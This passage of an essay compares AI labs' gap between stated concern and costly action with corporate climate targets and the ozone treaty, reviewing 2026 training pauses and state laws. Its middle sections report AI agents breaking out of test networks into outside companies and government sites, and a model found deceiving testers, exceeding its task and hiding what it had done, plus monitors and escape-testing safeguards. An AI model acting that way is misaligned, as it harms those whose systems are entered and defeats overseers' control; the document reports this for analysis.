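In other respects the comparison is weak. Billions of people emit carbon dioxide, whereas a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. AI is more like the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which relatively few companies made. Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed to cut those chemicals two years later. But manufacturers could develop substitutes, and a more capable model has no obvious substitute.

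Unlike climate scientists, who don't usually run oil companies, many of the leading experts on AI risk run AI companies or work for them. That gives outsiders a reason to doubt their warnings. It also gives some of them a power that climate scientists lack, because they can stop a training run themselves.

Experts also disagree far more about AI than about climate change. Nearly all climate scientists think people are warming the planet, while AI researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from almost nothing to more than half, so a lab may do little because its leaders think the danger is small. AI companies change course within months, while energy companies take decades, so a pattern that took years to show up in climate data might appear much sooner in AI, or never have time to develop.

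### Company climate targets that expired in 2020

Most of the climate evidence concerns households. How other companies handled their voluntary promises is a better guide to AI companies. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped mentioning their targets and never disclosed the result.

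Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its 2020 target in that year's financial statements. By then it had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Some companies replaced an old target with a more ambitious one, so a vanished target was not always a missed one. But among the vanished targets whose outcome Jiang and colleagues could work out from reported emissions, 63% would have been missed. If that rate held for all 320 companies whose targets vanished, about 28% of the whole sample fell short, rather than 8.5%. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

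Companies that missed their targets faced almost no consequences. The media covered only three of the 88, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from the stock market, environmental rating agencies or shareholders. Yet companies had gained better environmental ratings and warmer press coverage when they announced the targets. Shares in two of the three companies, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, did perform 4% to 6% worse than expected around the time of the articles. Two cases are too few to show that the articles were responsible, but they raise the possibility that companies suffer more for admitting failure than for keeping quiet.

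### Six predictions

Two older findings help predict when organisations act and how long they keep acting. In 1995 Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger reported that most kinds of local air and water pollution began to fall before a country's income reached $8,000 per person. The same year, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Thomas Selden found that carbon dioxide emissions kept rising with income at almost every level countries had reached. A city's residents breathe its smog and know roughly where it comes from, whereas carbon dioxide spreads around the world.

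In 2014 Justin Gallagher showed that Americans bought more flood insurance in the year after a flood, but the number of policies then fell steadily to its old level. The increase was only a third as large in places that stayed dry but shared a television market with the flooded area.

| Prediction for AI | Basis in climate research | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap acts come before costly ones | The Campbell paradigm, in which people who do hard things usually do easy ones too | A costly step by a lab that had said little about the danger |
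| Pledges without penalties lapse quietly | The emissions targets that Jiang and colleagues followed | Labs that keep such pledges, or pay a price for dropping them |
| Labs act sooner on harms that outsiders can trace to them alone | Local pollution compared with carbon dioxide | A lab that slows down over a rival's incident or a danger common to all labs |
| Concern rises faster than costly action | More alarm in the United States, but level emissions from buildings | Costly steps that multiply as fast as statements |
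| Vivid incidents bring action that fades | Flood insurance | Safeguards that outlast the public's attention |
| Labs propose joint limits but keep to none while the danger threshold is unknown | Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment | A joint limit that labs obey despite the uncertainty |

### What the labs held back in 2026

On 7 April, Axios recounts, Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It gave the preview version only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. A test result prompted this restriction, and outsiders could partly check it. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but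 a less clear gain in finding them.

Because of the restriction, Anthropic went about nine weeks without general sales of its strongest model. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class whose safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026).

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face breach and a test result. In the breach, OpenAI's agents also got into a second company, Modal Labs. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded from the test that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by reward, for the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned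 reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication, as were many smaller jobs that did not yet meet new security standards.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" without giving a total. It did estimate that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and said it would not bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitors work partly by reading the models' written reasoning, which does not always reflect what a model is trying to do (Fortune, 2026).

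The pause did not delay Astra for long. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the company's first at the Critical level and set out stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI launched it that month as GPT-6 Astra and released two more GPT-6 models soon after, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The hacking ability that had helped cause the pause therefore changed the conditions of Astra's release but did not prevent it.

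A second pause began on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed this was impossible. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes.

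OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Customers could still use ChatGPT. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. It resumed work on 1 October, after a pause of at most 11 days. OpenAI has since said that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, again without giving a figure.

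During that pause, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that tests had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. According to Gangwar, the model had also tried to hide what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI lost a launch it could have announced at its developer conference the next day. But GPT-6 Astra was already on the market and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so the gap in OpenAI's product line lasted only weeks.

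### Whether any lab slowed down without an incident or test of its own

All four decisions followed something a company had found in its own models. The government also delayed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 that summer, but neither company would have chosen to wait.

A rival's trouble seems to have had much less effect. When OpenAI described its pause in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reports. By then, Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real outside systems because someone had set up the test network wrongly. In response, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. Nolan later reported that only "dozens" of staff had already moved, so the size of that response is uncertain.

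The only plausible exception is the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November. Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted it, but six days earlier Mills had reported that the company was struggling to contain its unreleased models, so trouble with its own models may have contributed. If Amodei's account is complete, one lab has slowed down once over a danger that all the labs share. No lab is known to have slowed down because another one did.

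### How the predictions have fared

The prediction that easy acts come before those that require sacrifice has held. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of extinction three years before their companies held back any of these models. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have delayed training that year. This is weak evidence for the prediction, though, because almost any company will have made some statement before it gives anything up. The order could also reverse over shorter periods, as when Anthropic restricted Mythos two months before it called for a way to pause jointly.

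As predicted, pledges without penalties lapsed, but not always quietly. Ten months after the deadline, 63% of the 16 companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul had published one. That is close to the 61% of companies that met their emissions targets, although writing a document is far easier than cutting emissions. All four leading labs that had promised to pause near dangerous thresholds later weakened or dropped the promise.

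Anthropic explained its change at length and critics argued about it for months, so the change was not made "quietly". Anthropic was the most open of the four, so it may have drawn more criticism than companies that said less, as happened to FedEx and Kraft Heinz. Its investors seem to have been untroubled, since it had raised another $65 billion by early June. A company growing that fast might have raised the money anyway, but the episode resembles the lack of market reaction when companies missed their emissions targets.

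As predicted, labs have so far acted sooner on harms that outsiders can trace to them, though Anthropic's November delay may be an exception. OpenAI restricted its research computers immediately after the Hugging Face breach, but had kept training stronger models through years of general warnings. Psychology may not be needed to explain this, since a company learns about its own systems from an accident and can be sued over it. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments.

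Clear evidence that a developer's model caused harm doesn't guarantee that the developer will pause training. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Neither developer is known to have stopped training in response.

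It is undecided whether concern has risen faster than action that requires sacrifice, because the two have no common scale. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist hoped the industry would slow down. That was in September, when the company launched three models. But between April and November, OpenAI and Anthropic took at least five steps that sacrificed sales or research time, more than in any earlier year. These steps contradict some critics' stronger claim that warnings from AI companies never lead to sacrifices.

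It is also too early to tell whether the response to vivid incidents will fade. The pauses were short, but the accompanying safeguards grew. By November, OpenAI was training its models without live internet access, having teams of models test the barriers by trying to escape, and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use or public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* adds that the company could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. Flood insurance took years to return to its old level, and new incidents kept AI in the news throughout the autumn, so attention has had little time to fade.

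Some of these measures are also less firm than they sound. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation, as a goal.

The prediction about joint limits is also undecided. OpenAI has proposed that labs agree on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, and show at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate. The exact threshold remains open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI has also promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards, with or without government support. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment is a reason not to read much into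 such proposals. But the labs had not agreed on a joint limit by early December, so there has been no chance to see whether they would keep to one.

### Two predictions to check in 2027

These six predictions prove little because they were written in December 2026, after the events they cover. Climate research is so large that anyone who already knows what happened can find results to match. Gifford's list alone gives 29 reasons why people fail to act, while the ozone agreement could have supported a prediction of swift action. Two narrower predictions could still turn out to be wrong.

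If labs respond mainly to their own troubles, then during 2027 no leading lab will begin a delay of two weeks or more in training its newest model unless prompted by its own incident, its own test result or government pressure. One clear exception would refute this prediction. Outsiders would probably hear about such a delay, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced theirs, but would have to rely largely on the company's explanation for it.

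If action after vivid incidents fades, OpenAI will have dropped or weakened at least one of three safeguards by 18 November 2027, a year after it described them: training without live internet access, monitoring all activity by its most capable research models, and reviewing safety before a model moves to the next stage. Replacing a safeguard with a stricter one would not count as weakening it. The prediction fails if outside testers find all three still working. Another breach as serious as the one at Hugging Face would invalidate the test, because it would give OpenAI a new reason to keep the safeguards.

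## What turns stated concern into action

Researchers have run hundreds of field experiments on getting people to act on climate change. In 2023 Magnus Bergquist and colleagues pooled ten meta-analyses of these experiments, covering 430 studies, and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. When they counted each study only once and allowed for journals' preference for positive results, the effect fell to 0.18, or about 7 more people in every 100 doing what the researchers wanted. In 32 large trials, each with more than 9,000 participants, the increase was about 2 in 100.

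In experiments on climate-related behavior, financial incentives and comparisons with other people worked best, and education and feedback worked worst. University of Gothenburg's *Social comparisons better than knowledge in climate change mitigation interventions* lists recycling, greener transport and saving electricity among the behaviors the experiments targeted.

Even 2 in 100 may overstate the effect of persuasion without incentives. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 results from 91 field studies that offered no money. Small studies reported much larger effects than big ones, which often happens when small studies that find no effect go unpublished. After correcting for this, they put the probability that the average effect is zero at 98%. But when they left out the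 correction methods that rely on the link between a study's precision and its result, the data favoured neither an effect nor its absence.

Stern (2020), in *A reexamination on how behavioral interventions can promote household action*, had already warned against dismissing persuasion on the basis of an earlier analysis of the same studies. He argued that persuasion can achieve far more when someone also removes the practical obstacles. A leaflet about insulation, for example, is more useful to a household that can also get a grant and a reliable builder.

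### Messages that changed minds but not effort

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions in 63 countries. None made people work harder to pay for trees, but some changed outcomes that took less effort. Making climate change feel closer to home strengthened belief in it the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Frightening or saddening people raised their willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, the largest effect in the study.

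The three interventions that did best on belief, policy support and sharing seemed to reduce tree planting. They were also among the longest, so people may have run out of patience before the tree planting began. When the researchers adjusted for the time each intervention took, five others increased tree planting, including one that corrected people's mistakes about what others believed. But the researchers made this adjustment after seeing the results, so the finding needs a new test. In the chatbot experiment by Remshard and colleagues, people who talked to the personalised chatbot got better at ranking which actions cut emissions most, but this improvement did not explain their stronger intentions.

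Most of these methods suit households better than executives. A company that persuades 2 more customers in every 100 to save electricity can noticeably cut a country's emissions, but an effect that small is of little use when five people decide whether to train a model. Executives who already warn of extinction don't need more information about it. Comparing labs with each other could backfire with careful labs, as comparisons did with thrifty households. Incentives such as fines, legal liability or customers who insist on safety checks should carry over best.

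### Deciding in advance when to act

Implementation intentions, another technique from psychology, are plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". Unlike ordinary intentions, they specify when to act, so the person doesn't have to notice the moment and decide under pressure. Across 642 tests pooled in a 2024 meta-analysis, such plans improved what people thought, felt and did by 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations. They worked better when people were highly motivated, used the exact if-then wording and rehearsed the plan.

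The most relevant experiments for company boards concern groups that keep spending on a failing project. In *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups*, Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer had students in groups of three play a city council committee paying for a kindergarten. The news was good at first but worsened over three rounds, ending with the discovery of oil in the sandbox. Every group aimed to make the best decision and to judge the project as a neutral observer would. Half of them framed the second aim as an if-then plan that applied whenever they were about to decide on spending. Only the groups with a plan cut their spending after the bad news. In a second experiment, groups with a plan held their spending steady while the others increased theirs.

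Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2020) report that teams with shared if-then plans made better-informed decisions when members had to sacrifice something for the common good. In *Strategic Self-Regulation in Groups* (2020), they argue that such plans can help people contribute when others do and hold back when others don't.

A lab's board could use the same method. It might decide that if a model passes a named test of hacking ability, training stops that day and someone outside the product team decides when it resumes. Anthropic made a promise of this form in 2023, to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and later dropped it. A plan can help people do what they still want to do when the moment comes, but it can't make a board follow through once it has changed its mind. The evidence from groups is also limited, since the two kindergarten experiments involved 85 groups of students who had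 none of their own money at stake.

### How DuPont came to support a ban

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators, foams and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. It is the best-known case of an industry moving from words to costly action, although the initial promise achieved very little.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first described the danger from CFCs in 1974. The next year DuPont, the largest producer, pledged to stop making them "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". The pledge set no date and named nobody to judge the research. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) recount in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont also urged Congress to wait two or three years for better science and warned that industries connected with CFCs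 employed more than 200,000 Americans. DuPont said in a 1986 statement that it had thought there was time to study the problem first because the theory predicted only gradual damage.

Acting first also put American producers at a disadvantage. After Johnson Wax gave up CFCs in its sprays in 1975, other brands followed, and the US government banned most such uses. European governments did not, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. When new reports in the early 1980s suggested that ozone damage would be smaller than feared, DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. It had spent about $70 million on them by then, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005).

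In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Two DuPont scientists reviewed the evidence the following year and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant damage. In September 1986 the company publicly supported an international limit on CFCs, and Falkner credits this decision with breaking up the industry's united opposition.

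DuPont had commercial reasons too. Its managers expected strict American rules eventually and preferred a treaty that also bound their European rivals. CFCs had become cheap and barely profitable, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that price while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. Customers could afford the change because CFCs made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

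The treaty required countries to halve production by the end of the century. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its chairman said the company had acted on the evidence alone. Maxwell and Briscoe think the important decision came in 1986, and that by 1988 DuPont also knew regulators would soon demand faster cuts. DuPont still took a risk, because substitutes for the main uses, such as refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

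Thirteen producers then shared the work of testing whether the substitutes were toxic, while competing fiercely to sell them. In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch.

### Trade rules that made joining worthwhile

The treaty's negotiators also had to stop countries from staying out and taking the business that members gave up. The protocol committed its members to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined (Shepherd 2014, *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*). The more countries joined, the fewer customers and suppliers an outsider had left. The OECD called this use of trade restrictions novel. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no early signer had to act alone.

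Trade restrictions can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a country does better by joining an agreement if it expects most others to join. Economist Scott Barrett argues that the Paris climate agreement offers no such assurance, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific agreement, available alternatives and financial help for countries that would otherwise have lost out. It warns that AI moves faster, involves more varied developers and has more immediate effects on competition. AI doesn't yet meet any of the three conditions. But the Montreal negotiators didn't have full scientific agreement either, because researchers didn't prove that CFCs caused the ozone hole until after the treaty. The hole had frightened people enough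 to act before scientists fully agreed, and the Hugging Face breach has had some of the same effect on AI companies.

A bigger difference is that AI labs lack a substitute product. DuPont gave up an ageing product with thin margins and kept the rest of its business, whereas frontier models are most of what Anthropic and OpenAI sell. The nearest substitutes would be existing models and specialised ones, such as those for medicine or engineering, which a lab could keep selling during a slowdown.

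Trade measures would be easier to copy. A few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so governments that agreed on limits could refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out. This would work less well as developers learned to train strong models with fewer chips, and it would need the support of the chipmakers' home countries.

Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for companies that would gain from regulation and bringing them together with campaigners in a coalition of "the green and the greedy". Anthropic, which markets itself as cautious, is an obvious candidate. Insurers and firms that audit AI models could be others.

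### Making safety somebody's job

Each obstacle to acting on AI risk suggests its own remedy. Where responsibility is spread over hundreds of staff, a company can name one person who must approve a release and answer for it. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to personally certify its accounts, and they can go to prison for wilfully certifying false ones. An AI law could require an executive to sign a model's safety case in the same way.

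Whoever signs also needs to hear bad news. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat after journalists reported it. California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities, and from punishing those who do. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally, tell the person who reported a concern each month what they have done about it, and pass the reports to their directors every quarter, which makes it harder for directors to say they assumed somebody else was dealing with the problem.

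These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so they would help Evan Hubinger or Samuel Marks more than Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable. California's general whistleblower law covers other staff, but mainly for reporting illegal activity, and most of what Coxon objected to was legal.

### Promises that take effect together

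When people think that acting alone is useless, the best remedy is a promise that binds them only if others make it too. Suppose five labs are asked to sign an agreement to delay their next training runs by three months. It takes effect on 1 March only if, by then, all five have signed and inspectors have confirmed that they can monitor the labs' data centres. A lab that signs loses nothing if another refuses, and refusing is awkward because everyone can see who prevented the delay.

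If each lab promises to stop only once its rivals have stopped, no lab can go first and they all wait. DuPont's 1975 pledge to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful also allowed delay, because the company itself decided whether the condition had been met. It took 13 years to announce that it would stop. A conditional promise needs a deadline, an independent judge of whether the condition has been met, and a requirement that all the labs act at the same time. The labs' statements in favour of a joint slowdown include none of these so far.

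Verification makes such promises believable. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the chips, track their sale and compare a data centre's power use with the work its owner reports. It would be much harder to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same chips, such as answering customers' questions, without seeing trade secrets. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would set a threshold for computing power. Above it, auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could halt development if the risk was unacceptable.

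### Asking staff in confidence

If staff misjudge how many of their colleagues want to slow down, a confidential poll could correct them. An outside organisation would ask each lab's employees what they would support and what share of their colleagues they think would agree, then publish both figures for each lab. It would need to leave out small teams so that managers couldn't work out who said what. Unlike an open letter, a poll also includes people who disagree or don't want to be named.

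Corrections of this kind have made people more willing to talk about climate change but have seldom led them to give money, so the effect may be modest. Publishing the results of a staff poll could also discourage action if few employees wanted a slowdown. Executives would still learn whether their employees would support a delay, and a poll costs almost nothing compared with a training run.

### What the state laws require

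A company that fears losing business to less careful rivals needs rules that bind those rivals too. Three American states have passed such rules for frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines of up to $1 million per violation also apply to misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

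New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and imposes similar duties. It is also the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits could matter more than the fines, because until now outsiders have mostly had to rely on what companies say about themselves.

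The fines are tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue, which came to about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But a violation could still hurt a company's reputation or help someone who sues it. Legal duties can also change priorities inside a company. The IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed considered regulatory compliance when deciding which risks to deal with first.

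Little is known yet about how well companies comply. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce rules that companies write for themselves. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach may reveal more about what courts expect of developers, but the state filed it only in November.

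None of these laws deals with competition over speed, the kind labs complain about most. They require companies to disclose more, but a lab that races can comply as easily as one that doesn't. Dario Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would bind all American labs equally, but not Chinese ones without an international agreement. A limit based on computing power could also miss a dangerous model that a developer trained unusually efficiently.

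### Incumbents and silence

Critics say safety rules protect big companies from smaller rivals. The ozone rules did this: small producers, especially in poorer countries, lost the most because they couldn't develop the substitutes. The treaty still worked, and Congress taxed some of the extra profit that large producers would have made from scarce CFCs. The state AI laws reduce the problem by placing most duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. A company that grows past that threshold will still have to pay for an audit, which a larger company can afford more easily.

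Public pressure could also discourage leaders from voicing concern. An executive who says that AI could kill everyone is easier to accuse of hypocrisy than one who calls the danger exaggerated. Something similar happened with the corporate climate targets, where the few companies that attracted press coverage for missing theirs had all admitted it.

If labs are judged only against what their leaders say, the easiest way for a lab to close its value-action gap is to stop talking about the risk. Rules that set the same minimum for every large developer would weaken that incentive, because a lab could not escape them by keeping quiet. Journalists and graders can also help by judging labs on what they do about the danger, whether or not their leaders admit to it.
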